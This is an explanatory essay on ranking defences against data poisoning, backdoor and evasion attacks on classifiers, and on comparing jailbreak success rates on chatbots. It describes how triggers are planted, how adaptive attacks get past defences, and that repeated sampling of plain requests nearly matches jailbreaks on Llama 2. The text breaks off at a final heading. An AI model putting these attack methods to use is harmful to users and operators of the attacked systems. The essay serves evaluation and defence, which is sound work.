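# Ranking defences against poisoning, backdoor and evasion attacks on one scale: what a common metric can and cannot show

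## Poisoning, backdoor and evasion: the threats, the defences and the basic measurements

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Much of the work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs into classes, and much of it deals with poisoning, backdoors and evasion. A poisoning attacker alters the training data to make the trained model worse. A backdoor attacker plants a hidden behaviour in the model that appears only when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. An evasion attacker leaves the model as it is and alters an input at the time of use so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers have built defences against all three, usually against one threat at a time, and they score them differently depending on the threat.

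The differences matter as soon as somebody has to choose. Suppose a team with time to install one defence receives this comparison:

| Defence | Tested against | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Poisoning | 0.75 |
| Backdoor remover | Backdoor | 0.94 |
| Adversarially trained model (trained on attacked images) | Evasion | 0.58 |

Sorted by score, the backdoor remover comes first with 0.94 and the adversarially trained model last with 0.58, but the scores measure different things. The remover's 0.94 is a defence effectiveness rate (DER), which combines the fall in the attacker's success with any loss of ordinary accuracy. The filter's 0.75 is the share of lost accuracy that it recovered. The adversarially trained model's 0.58 is the share of photographs it still classified correctly under attack. The ordering can therefore be meaningless even if every score is accurate. To judge it, the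 team has to know what the attacker did in each test and what the testers counted.

### One classifier under three attacks

For *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained four standard networks to recognise road signs in photographs. They used the GTSRB collection, which has 43 kinds of sign, 39,209 training photographs and 12,630 test photographs. Without an attack, the networks classified between 97.6% and 98.8% of the test photographs correctly.

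Suppose that some of the training photographs come from outside contributors, and one contributor labels stop signs as speed limits. The model trains on the false labels and misreads signs once it is in use. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call this availability poisoning when it degrades the model's overall performance. The attacker may have to flip the labels on a large share of the training data, and the damage is usually easy to notice because the ordinary performance figures drop.

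A poisoner can also try to make the model misread a few chosen inputs, such as the photographs of one sign at one junction, without affecting the rest. The NIST taxonomy calls this targeted poisoning. The attacker may not need to change any labels; in a clean-label attack, they alter only the training photographs. Ten misread photographs out of 12,630 change the overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a defence's record at recovering accuracy is almost no evidence of how well it stops targeted poisoning.

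In a backdoor attack, the contributor pastes a small yellow square onto some of the training photographs and labels them all as speed limits, so the model learns to associate the square with that class. Later the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign. The attack succeeds if the model classifies the sign as a speed limit, the class the attacker picked. The model still classifies photographs without the square correctly, which a careful attacker wants because an ordinary test then won't detect the attack.

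Evasion needs no access to training. In projected gradient descent (PGD), an attacker who has a copy of the model calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, makes that change, trims it back to a permitted size and repeats. Attackers without a copy can submit photographs and use the model's answers to guide their changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong class or, in the stricter version, a wrong class the attacker chose. Real attackers may not use optimisation. In one case from the taxonomy, analysts found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

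### Where the categories overlap

Researchers have also carried out evasion attacks by putting black and white stickers on physical road signs. A sticker on a stop sign could therefore be part of either a backdoor attack or an evasion attack, and nobody could tell which from a photograph of the sign. A backdoor sticker works because somebody tampered with the model beforehand, whereas an evasion sticker exploits a weakness in a model that nobody tampered with. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training and test data.

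Backdoors overlap with poisoning even more. The NIST taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning as a type of poisoning, alongside availability and targeted poisoning. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) likewise uses a single heading, poison robustness, for defences against data that degrades a model and data that plants a trigger. A row marked "poisoning" in a ranking may well therefore contain backdoor results.

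Poisoning and backdoor attacks overlap only partly, because an attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data that the defender sees. The attacker may control the training code or supply a finished model with the trigger already in its weights. Filtering the training data does not protect against a backdoor that arrives in a downloaded model. Of the 20 attacks in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, 12 need only the training data, seven need control of the training process, and one is listed under both headings. The tidiest convention is to use "poisoning" for attacks without a trigger and "backdoor" for attacks with one, however the attacker planted it, which also prevents a ranking from counting the same test twice.

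Even when attacks are clearly named, each row of a ranking needs a threat model that states what the attacker wants and knows, and what and how much the attacker can change. The label "backdoor" alone doesn't specify most of this.

### The defences, stage by stage

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort defences by when in a model's life the defender acts: before, during or after training, at deployment, or at inference, when the model classifies a new input. The deployment stage concerns attacks on a model's stored weights, which fall outside the three threats here. The survey also leaves out poisoning without a trigger, for which the NIST taxonomy is the better guide. Wu, Wei and colleagues use "post-training" to mean inspecting or repairing a finished model, while Duddu and colleagues use it for changes to a model's inputs or outputs at inference.

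The defender can filter the data before training the final model. One early method, Reject on Negative Impact, tests each training example and drops it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. In activation clustering, a method against backdoors, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, records its internal responses to every photograph in a class, and splits those responses into two groups. If the responses to the stop-sign photographs form two clearly separate clusters, one of them probably corresponds to the photographs with the trigger.

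How well filtering works depends on the amount of poison, but the sources appear to conflict on how. Vassilev and colleagues say that filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data. In the *BackdoorBench* experiments, attack success after several defences that filter data mostly rose with the share of poisoned data, and Wu and colleagues suggest that more poisoned examples get past the filter when there are more of them. Both can be true, because a filter that catches 95% of 1,960 poisoned photographs still leaves 98, more than the 39 that make up a whole attack on 0.1% of GTSRB.

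During training, the usual defence against evasion is adversarial training. The defender attacks the model while it is still learning and trains it on the attacked photographs with their correct labels. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the defender looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

L₁(f(x), y) + λ · max L₂(f(x + ε), y)

Here f(x) is the model's output for photograph x and y is the correct label. L₁ is the error on the unaltered photograph. The second term is the error under the worst permitted perturbation ε, weighted by λ. The method takes a lot of computation because it has to find that worst perturbation repeatedly, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered photographs.

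Training-stage defences against poisoning and backdoors mostly try to limit the influence of bad examples. Against poisoning, the defender can use a trimmed loss, which leaves out the examples the model fits worst, or train several models and combine their predictions by vote. Anti-backdoor learning exploits the fact that triggers are so easy to learn that the error on marked photographs falls unusually fast in the first rounds of training. The defender sets aside the examples with suspiciously low error and later trains the model to unlearn them.

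After training, the defender may have only a finished model of doubtful origin and a small set of clean photographs. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that clean photographs do not activate, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them, and then trains the model a little further to restore its accuracy. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every photograph to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and the defender retrains the model to ignore the pattern. The method assumes that the trigger is fixed, but newer attacks vary it from one image to the next.

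The defender can screen inputs at inference. STRIP, a backdoor defence, overlays other images on the incoming photograph and measures how much the model's predictions vary. They vary widely for an ordinary photograph, but the model tends to keep predicting the same class for one with a trigger. Against evasion, the defender can train a detector to reject suspicious photographs or use a generative model to clean them before classification. Detection has a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that bypassed ten detectors, and a later result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Rejection also complicates scoring, because the evaluator must decide how to count a rejected photograph.

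Some defences against both training-time and test-time attacks come with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, used against evasion, classifies many noisy copies of a photograph and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by enough, a proof shows that no perturbation below a certain size can change it. Deep Partition Aggregation, used against poisoning, splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among them. If 60 of 100 models answer "stop" and 30 answer "speed limit", each inserted photograph can move at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", because it enters only one part. Fourteen inserted photographs would leave the vote at 46 to 44 at worst, so no choice of fourteen can overturn it. These guarantees hold only for the stated type and size of attack, and often for only some of the test inputs. Most defences have no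 guarantee and are supported only by experiments.

### The basic measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly:

**clean accuracy = unaltered test inputs classified correctly / all unaltered test inputs**

If the road-sign classifier gets 960 of 1,000 photographs right, its clean accuracy is 960/1,000 = 0.96. Clean accuracy is measured under every threat, but for different reasons. Availability poisoning attacks damage it directly, while under backdoor and evasion attacks it mainly shows how much the defence reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

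The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attack attempts that produce the outcome defined as success:

**attack success rate = attempts that produce the attacker's outcome / all attempts**

To measure the attack success rate (ASR) for the backdoor, a tester adds the yellow square to test photographs. The tester should exclude photographs that already show a speed limit, since they would count as successes without any attack. If 950 photographs remain and the model assigns 931 of them to the speed-limit class, the ASR is 931/950 = 0.98. If a defence reduces that count to 38, the ASR falls to 38/950 = 0.04.

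A model with a low ASR can still misclassify the signs, so Wu and colleagues also report the share of triggered inputs that receive their original, correct class. If 836 of the 950 marked photographs do, this share is 0.88. Another 76 photographs are assigned to a third class, neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. The share assigned to a third class tends to grow with the number of classes, as it did across the four datasets in *BackdoorBench*, from CIFAR-10 with ten classes to Tiny ImageNet with 200.

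Unfortunately the benchmark calls this share "robust accuracy", a name that already has another meaning in work on evasion. The abbreviation R-Acc, which the benchmark also uses, is safer for the backdoor quantity. In the evasion sense, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation:

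**robust accuracy = test inputs classified correctly under every permitted perturbation / all test inputs**

Nobody can try every perturbation, so testers run strong attacks and count the photographs that the model still classifies correctly. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for evasion defences, uses a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Each attack runs only on the photographs that the previous ones failed to break, meaning those they could not get the model to misclassify. Suppose the adversarially trained model classifies 960 of 1,000 photographs correctly before the attacks, which then break 380 of them. Its robust accuracy is 580/1,000 = 0.58. That figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might break more. A certified method gives a lower bound, which is often well below the figure measured with attacks.

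The same test also yields an attack success rate (ASR), which depends on the denominator. If the tester counts only photographs that the model classified correctly before the attack, the ASR is 380/960, or about 0.40. Subtracting the robust accuracy from 1 gives 0.42, because that figure includes the 40 photographs that the model had already misclassified.

None of these figures means much without the attack budget, the limit on what the attacker may change. For poisoned data the budget is normally a fraction:

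**poisoning budget = altered or added training examples / all training examples**

The *BackdoorBench* experiments use budgets from 0.1% to 10% of the training images. On GTSRB, a 5% budget is about 1,960 photographs. For evasion, the budget limits the change to each input. The common setting on small images is 8/255, which lets the attacker move each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, roughly 3% of the range. Another version limits the total size of the change across the whole image. Croce and colleagues take their limits from earlier researchers, who chose them so that the correct label should stay the same after the change.

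In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. No separate fraction measures this, but an adaptive attack can change the numerator in all the others. Suppose a defender rounds off the pixel values before classification. Rounding leaves PGD without a usable gradient, the signal that shows which way to change each pixel, so the attack fails and the tester reports a robust accuracy of 900/1,000. An attacker who knows about the rounding replaces that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The score drops to, say, 300/1,000, which means the first test wrongly counted the model as robust on 600 photographs.

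A test that is too weak overstates robust accuracy and understates attack success, and both errors make the defence look stronger than it is. This has happened often enough to shape how the field tests defences. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for the purpose. Croce and colleagues exclude some kinds of defence from their leaderboard, including models with zero gradients and models with random components, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably.

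## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

The team with time for one defence has a table that scores the backdoor remover at 0.94, the data filter at 0.75 and the adversarially trained model at 0.58. Before checking those figures, the team has to decide what question they should answer. It might be which defence is the best of its kind, which one removes more of the threat it targets, which one to install first, or whether the road-sign system will be safe afterwards. People often use one ranking to answer all four questions, though each needs different evidence.

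### What each question needs

To find out whether the data filter is the best defence against poisoning, the team needs to compare it with other poisoning defences tested on the same data against the same attacks. The backdoor remover's score is irrelevant to that question. The same reasoning applies to the backdoor and evasion defences, so the team ends up with three separate rankings, one for each type of attack.

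Even a list for a single threat can mislead. *SoK* (2025), a review of how backdoor defences are evaluated, found that researchers test the vast majority only against outdated attacks in which the attacker controls the labels. The choice of reference point matters too. According to *TARE* (2026), attacked models on the public BackdoorBench leaderboard had clean accuracies spread over 31 points, and two of the defences brought them all back to within a 3.5-point band. The same final accuracy can therefore count as a large loss or as none, depending on how badly the attack had damaged the model, and changing the reference reorders some of the defences. For evasion, *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defences against several kinds of perturbation, and different defences lead its leaderboards for average and worst-case performance.

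Small gaps may also be noise. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compared the top ten entries on a leaderboard for AI systems that repair software. Huang required a gap of at least two percentage points and a confidence interval that excluded zero, and 39 of the 45 pairs failed at least one requirement.

The team might instead ask whether the backdoor remover undoes more of the backdoor problem than the filter undoes of the poisoning problem. That requires a measurement before and after each defence. For the adversarially trained model, the team has only the score after the defence, 0.58. If this model and an undefended one both classify 96% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the undefended one scores 0 under the same attack, the defence has removed about 60% of the damage. If the undefended one scores 0.30, the figure is about 42%.

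Deciding which defence to install first requires facts from outside the test: how often each attack occurs, how much harm a successful one does, what the defence costs to run, and which other protections are already in place. A calculation of expected loss can combine these, but good figures are scarce. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 28 organisations, which feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. By contrast, the real incidents in the NIST taxonomy's section on evasion include more than 80,000 attempts to fool identity checks that ID.me, a face-recognition service, found in the second half of 2020. Some were by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else. Neither the survey nor the count gives a rate of successful attacks, and the threats to a road-sign system may not resemble either.

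Safety depends on the absolute level of protection, so a defence's rank cannot establish it. The top-ranked defence may still be inadequate, and even the best backdoor remover leaves the model open to evasion. To establish safety, the team would have to set an acceptable failure rate and test the whole system against every relevant threat. The NIST taxonomy notes that a defence's effectiveness also depends on unforeseen attacks, and recommends that inventors try to break their own defences.

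### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out when two attack success rates support a conclusion about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Its running example is jailbreaking, which means rewording a request or changing a chatbot's settings so that the chatbot complies with something it should refuse.

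Suppose one jailbreak succeeds on 65% of the test requests and another on 40%. Anyone who concludes from this that the first jailbreak is better is also making a claim about requests outside the test, and about what "better" means. The measured rate is an estimate of the quantity the tester wants to know, which is called the estimand, and a claim of superiority is a comparison of estimands.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the point with a clinical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on standard care. The researchers need enough patients to rule out chance and a reason to treat three-year survival as the right measure of which treatment is better, given side effects and cost. Suppose they had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care. Everyone alive at three years was also alive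 at two, so the new treatment would have an advantage even if it worked no better than standard care, and adding patients would not remove that bias.

For an attack, the estimand depends on a threat model, which they write as M = (s, D, C). The success criterion s determines whether a given response counts as a success. D is the distribution of goals, meaning the things attackers want and how often each comes up. C covers the conditions, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

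**α = P[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from D under conditions C**

Here P is a harmful request and L(P) is the system's response to it under attack, so α is the probability that the attack succeeds on a randomly drawn request. A tester can only approximate α, using a judge (a person or program that marks responses) in place of s and a finite list of requests in place of D.

Their condition for a meaningful comparison has two parts. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are comparable, so that a difference between them would bear on the claim. Measurement validity means that each success rate measures its own estimand well.

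#### The repeated-sampling experiment

Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 study, which reported that the Generation Exploitation method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 chat model, against 31% for a rival method, GCG. For each request, Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG had only one response per request, so the two figures estimate different things. Even if each response had just a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries would be 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98.

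Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests, taking 49 responses to each request under each setting. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, about 20% of single responses succeeded under every setting except the highest temperatures, which make responses most random. But when they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the success rate rose with temperature.

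The success rate with one try can differ from the rate with 49. For example, if two of ten requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other eight never do, the success rate is 20% with either one try or 49. If each of the ten succeeds one time in five at a higher temperature, the rate for a single try is again 20%, but 49 tries per request will almost certainly succeed on all ten.

They also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that other study had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but repeating a plain request may have worked about as well as a sophisticated attack. Huang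 found a similar effect outside security. On one benchmark for AI agents, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points.

#### Errors in the measurement itself

Two estimands can be comparable even when the tests measure them badly. One jailbreaking study used ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the provider's policy and found that complying with one request would clearly violate it, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

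Judges introduce errors of their own. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected attack success rate is then

**TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)**

In their example, two systems each have a true success probability of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures as successes on the first system. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures.

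Testing two systems with an identical procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison. If developers have trained one system on the benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in both systems. An identical procedure is also not necessary. Somebody measuring toxic speech in Canada needs different tests for English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both tests follow one definition of toxic speech. Using different procedures for poisoning, backdoors and evasion therefore does not by itself rule out a comparison.

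Chouldechova and colleagues present the two parts together as a sufficient condition, although they describe comparable estimands as necessary. A ranking based on imperfect measurements can therefore still be right. In their formula, a judge with the same error rates on both systems shrinks the gap between them but keeps their order, as long as its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate. With rates of 90% and 30%, for example, true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.60 and 0.54. Without some reason to expect similar errors on both systems, we can't assume that the measured order is right.

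### Applying the test to the three threats

Their formal definition covers attacks made through prompts, and they note that attacks using access to a model's weights would need a different setup. Poisoning and backdoor attacks change the model itself, so the estimand has to average over training runs as well as inputs. With that extension, the three threats differ on every part of the threat model. Targeted poisoning has its own row in the table because its success event differs from that of availability poisoning.

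| Threat | Success event | Averaged over | Attacker's access | Moment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Overall accuracy falls | Ordinary inputs | Part of the training data | Training |
| Targeted poisoning | A chosen input gets the wrong class | Chosen inputs and training runs | Part of the training data | Training |
| Backdoor | An input with the trigger gets the attacker's class | Inputs with the trigger | Training data, training process or finished model, and the input | Before use and at use |
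| Evasion | Some permitted change causes a wrong class | Inputs, each attacked separately | The input, plus a copy of the model or its answers | Use |

Attacks differ in what counts as success, so identical model behaviour can give different success rates. In the earlier road-sign example, the defended model still assigned 38 of the 950 marked photographs to the attacker's class, and another 76 to some third class. Only the 38 count towards the attack success rate of 0.04. The usual criterion for evasion counts any wrong class, which gives 114/950, or 0.12. Availability poisoning has no success event for a single photograph, because the model might have misread that photograph anyway. The tester can only measure a fall in average accuracy.

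Percentages can also refer to different populations. Schwarzschild and colleagues report 92% success for feature collision, a targeted poisoning attack, averaged over 100 trials. Each trial has its own target image, so the figure shows how often the attack succeeds on its one chosen image. The road-sign backdoor's original 0.98 is the share of marked photographs that a single model misread. The authors regard this difference as inessential, since somebody could design a poisoning attack on a whole collection of images. A tester could therefore make the populations more alike, but the backdoor attacker would still need to add a trigger at the time of use.

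Evasion scores also involve something like repeated sampling. Robust accuracy counts a photograph as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it, whereas a backdoor test normally applies one known trigger once. The adversarially trained model's 0.58 is therefore an attempt at a worst-case figure, unlike the backdoor remover's score. Within evasion research, Croce and colleagues recount a criticism of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for reporting average rather than worst-case performance over several attacks.

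The probabilities assume attackers with different access at different stages. The backdoor figure of 0.04 is the chance of success once somebody has tampered with the training data and can also put a sticker on a sign. The evasion figure of 0.42 assumes an untampered model and an attacker with enough access to search for a harmful change. Neither figure includes the chance that an attacker gets that access. Ordinary training choices also affect success rates. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added standard data augmentation, such as random flips and crops, success fell from 92% to 51% for feature collision and from 88% to 19% for another poisoning attack. A difference between two rows could therefore come from training choices or unequal attack strength rather than from the defences.

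Attack success is easier to measure for a classifier than for a chatbot, because it depends on the predicted class and needs no judge. Measurement errors come mostly from the attacks, which may be too weak or break their own stated limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some "clean-label" attacks, which should leave training images looking natural, visibly distorted them, in one case turning a cat into an unrecognisable image. Catching such images does not show that a defence works against clean-label poisoning.

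A simpler problem is that the team's table contains only three of the nine possible tests of three defences against three threats. Huang calls a comparison unsupported when the question gives weight to a condition in which one of the systems has no results. Here no threat has results for all three defences, so reweighting the scores cannot rank the defences overall without assumptions about the six missing tests.

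It also doesn't help that all three scores run from 0 to 1. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that some benchmarks correlated more strongly with others that shared their score format or task structure than with those supposed to measure the same concept.

### Which questions survive

A comparison can still identify the best defence against each threat, provided that the defences compared for that threat faced the same threat model and the tests were valid. This gives three winners, one for each threat, but does not rank them against each other.

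The team can still ask which defence removes more of a threat, but only in a narrower form. With before-and-after figures for every row, it could say that one defence removed 96% of the backdoor successes in its test and another recovered 75% of the accuracy lost in its own. These percentages can be compared, but each is a share of the damage done by the attack in that test. Removing 96% of a rare and minor problem may protect the road-sign system less than removing 75% of a common one.

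The team cannot decide which defence to buy from the scores alone, but the scores can help once it has estimates of frequency and cost. No ranking can show that the defended system is safe, however good the measurements. Showing that a system has a weakness takes only one successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues call this using an attack as an "existence proof", and exclude it from their argument because it involves no comparison of rates.

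### Choosing between unlike things

A manager could fairly object that organisations compare unlike things all the time. When the budget covers only one defence, declining to choose is itself a decision to leave the system as it is. The NIST taxonomy says that organisations may have to make trade-offs between desirable properties and decide which to prioritise.

Chouldechova and colleagues also allow for this. They consider comparing a chatbot's attack success rates for different kinds of harm, such as crime and adult content. Such comparisons are usually unsound, because one set of requests may be much harder to refuse than the other. But if both sets reflect the requests that real users send, a higher rate for crime means that the chatbot misbehaves more often on such requests in actual use, though not that it is more vulnerable to them in some absolute sense. A road-sign operator could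 similarly estimate, for each threat, how many of the signs that vehicles pass in a year the model would misread because of an attack. The success event and the population would then be the same for all three threats.

The need to decide therefore justifies a choice based on stated estimates and priorities, which others can inspect and dispute. Huang similarly argues that a leaderboard score combining success with cost can identify the best system only under a stated rule, and that a different system may be best under a different rule.

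By sorting 0.94, 0.75 and 0.58, the team treats a 0.01 gain in DER as worth the same as 0.01 of lost accuracy recovered or 0.01 of robust accuracy. Nobody chose those equal weights for a reason, so the sorted table isn't a rule for choosing a defence, even if the team has to pick one. A manager who expects stickers on signs and trusts the training data could sensibly pick the adversarially trained model, which comes last in the table.

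Such a choice is also not evidence of which defence is technically stronger. If the team stops accepting photographs from outside contributors, the data filter becomes less worth buying, even though it works as well as before.

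## Reading what each score measures

To interpret any score in its table, the team needs to know the formula, the range of possible values, the reference point, the score for a defence that changes nothing (the do-nothing value), and whether a loss of clean accuracy lowers the score.

The invented results below would produce the team's three scores. The undefended classifier has a clean accuracy of 94%, with or without the backdoor.

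| Defence | Quantity measured under attack | Undefended | Defended | Clean accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, the data filter | Accuracy after training on poisoned data | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| B, the backdoor remover | Attack success rate | 98% | 8% | 91% |
| E, the adversarially trained model | Robust accuracy | 0% | 58% | 86% |

P's 93% is its accuracy when the training data contains no poison.

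### Scores for poisoning defences

The recovery ratio is the accuracy that the defence restores, divided by the accuracy that the attack removed:

**recovery ratio = (accuracy with attack and defence − accuracy with attack alone) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with attack alone)**

For P this is (88 − 70)/(94 − 70) = 18/24 = 0.75. A defence that changes nothing scores 0, and one that restores all the lost accuracy scores 1. The ratio falls below 0 if the defence lowers accuracy further, and exceeds 1 if the defended model is more accurate than the clean one.

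A weak attack makes the ratio unstable, because the denominator is the accuracy lost to the attack. If poisoning had lowered accuracy only from 94% to 93%, a defended model at 94% would score 1 and one at 92% would score −1. Ordinary variation between training runs could produce either result.

Retained accuracy avoids that problem by dividing by the clean accuracy:

**retained accuracy = accuracy with attack and defence / clean accuracy**

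P scores 88/94 = 0.936, but doing nothing scores 70/94 = 0.745. The do-nothing score also depends on the strength of the attack. Against an attack that lowers accuracy only to 90%, doing nothing scores 90/94 = 0.957, which is higher than P's score against the stronger attack.

The recovery ratio is better for judging what the filter contributes, and retained accuracy is better for judging how good the resulting model is. Both use accuracy on unaltered test photographs, so they include any accuracy lost because of the filter during a poisoned run. Neither includes the point of accuracy that P loses when there is no poison.

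### Scores for backdoor defences

The simplest backdoor score is 1 − ASR, which is 0.92 for B. With no defence, the score is 0.02, because the attack fails on 2% of photographs. The score does not include clean accuracy, so a ruined model that labelled every photograph a stop sign would score a perfect 1 if the attacker's target label were a speed limit.

A second option is the fall in ASR. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences, calls this the "attack rate deduction" and reports the loss of clean accuracy separately. B scores 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90, and doing nothing scores 0.

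A defence cannot lower an attack's success rate (ASR) by more than its starting value, so the size of the reduction partly depends on how well the attack worked before the defence. In the *TrojanZoo* experiments, adversarial retraining lowered the ASR of BadNets, a simple attack with a fixed patch as its trigger, by 83.2 points from 93.3%, and that of another attack, TrojanNN, by 89.6 points from 99.9%. The second reduction is more than six points larger, although both attacks ended at about 10%.

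Wu and colleagues define DER in *BackdoorBench* as

**DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2**

Each fall is the attacked model's score before the defence minus its score after. For B, ASR falls by 0.90 and clean accuracy by 0.03, so DER is (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935. DER can range from 0 to 1.

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5. B's 0.935 is therefore 0.435 above that baseline, and does not mean that B is 93.5% effective. The division by 2 also halves every gap between defences. If two defences reduce accuracy by the same amount and one lowers ASR by ten more points, their DERs differ by only 0.05.

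The formula gives one point of ASR the same weight as one point of clean accuracy, so a defence can ruin the classifier and still score slightly better than no defence. If clean accuracy falls from 94% to 10% and ASR from 98% to 10%, the DER is (0.88 − 0.84 + 1)/2 = 0.52, compared with 0.50 for leaving the model unchanged. The max(0, ·) operations replace negative values with zero, so a defence that raises ASR from 50% to 80% receives the same score as one that leaves it at 50%.

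DER also leaves out R-Acc, the share of marked photographs that receive their correct class. Wu and colleagues define a companion score, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in R-Acc. If B raised R-Acc from 2% to 85%, it would score (0.83 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.90.

### Scores for evasion defences and detectors

E's robust accuracy of 0.58 is an absolute level, so the undefended model's score is not subtracted from it. The do-nothing value is the undefended model's score under the same attack, which is 0 here. E could score at most 0.86, its clean accuracy, because a photograph that the model misclassifies without an attack already counts as a failure.

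Losing clean accuracy therefore affects the score only by lowering its maximum. E's clean accuracy is eight points below the undefended model's, but its score includes no deduction for that loss. On robust accuracy alone, E ranks above a model with 57% robust accuracy and 94% clean accuracy, although many operators would prefer the second model.

Evaluating a detector requires both its detection rate, the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean inputs it flags. Pang and colleagues use the standard names, true positive rate and false positive rate. Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

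Detectors are usually compared by their detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, say 5%. A detector that flags 5% of inputs at random catches 5% of attacks, so 5% is a more useful baseline than the 0% scored by a detector that never flags anything. Clean accuracy affects this score only through the false alarms. Even at a 5% rate, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If a detector that catches 90% of attacks screens 10,000 clean photographs and ten attacked ones, it raises nine correct alarms and 500 false ones.

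### How the choice of formula changes the winner

The table applies each formula to the invented results. No detector appears in the example, so the last row has no score.

| Score | Range | Reference point | Do-nothing value | Does lost clean accuracy count? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery ratio | No fixed minimum; normally up to 1 | Attacked model and clean model | 0 | Only loss that appears under poisoning | P: 0.75 |
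| Retained accuracy | 0 to about 1 | Clean model | 0.745 | Only loss that appears under poisoning | P: 0.936 |
| DER | 0 to 1 | Attacked model | 0.5 | Yes | B: 0.935 |
| 1 − ASR | 0 to 1 | None | 0.02 | No | B: 0.92 |
| Attack-rate reduction | −1 to 1 | Attacked model | 0 | No | B: 0.90 |
| Robust accuracy | 0 to the defended model's clean accuracy | None | 0 | Only as a ceiling | E: 0.58 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 0 to 1 | Fixed false-alarm rate | 0, or 0.05 for random flags | Only through false alarms | – |

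B leads when the team uses the recovery ratio, DER and robust accuracy, as in its original table. If the team switches to retained accuracy and 1 − ASR, P leads with 0.936 and B drops to 0.92. The defences and the test results are the same in both rankings. Someone who wanted P or B to win could choose formulas that produce that result, and each formula would look reasonable by itself.

Some of the high scores mean little when compared with the do-nothing values, which are the scores with no defence. P's 0.936 is only 0.191 above its do-nothing value, while B's 0.92 is 0.90 above its own. A filter that did nothing would score 0.745 for retained accuracy and rank above E, even though E stopped the attack on more than half the photographs.

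Subtracting the do-nothing value from every score would remove that absurdity but would not make the results comparable, because a gain of 0.191 in retained accuracy and a fall of 0.90 in ASR are different quantities. Converting them to a common measure, such as the share of damage removed, requires further choices.

### What the accuracy loss in DER contains

DER is the only score in the table that directly subtracts the loss of clean accuracy. The *TARE* audit found two problems with attributing that loss to the removal of the backdoor. Many defences alter a model's weights whether or not it has a backdoor, so some of the loss may be unrelated to removal. The loss also depends on how accurate the attacked model was at the start.

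#### The never-poisoned twin

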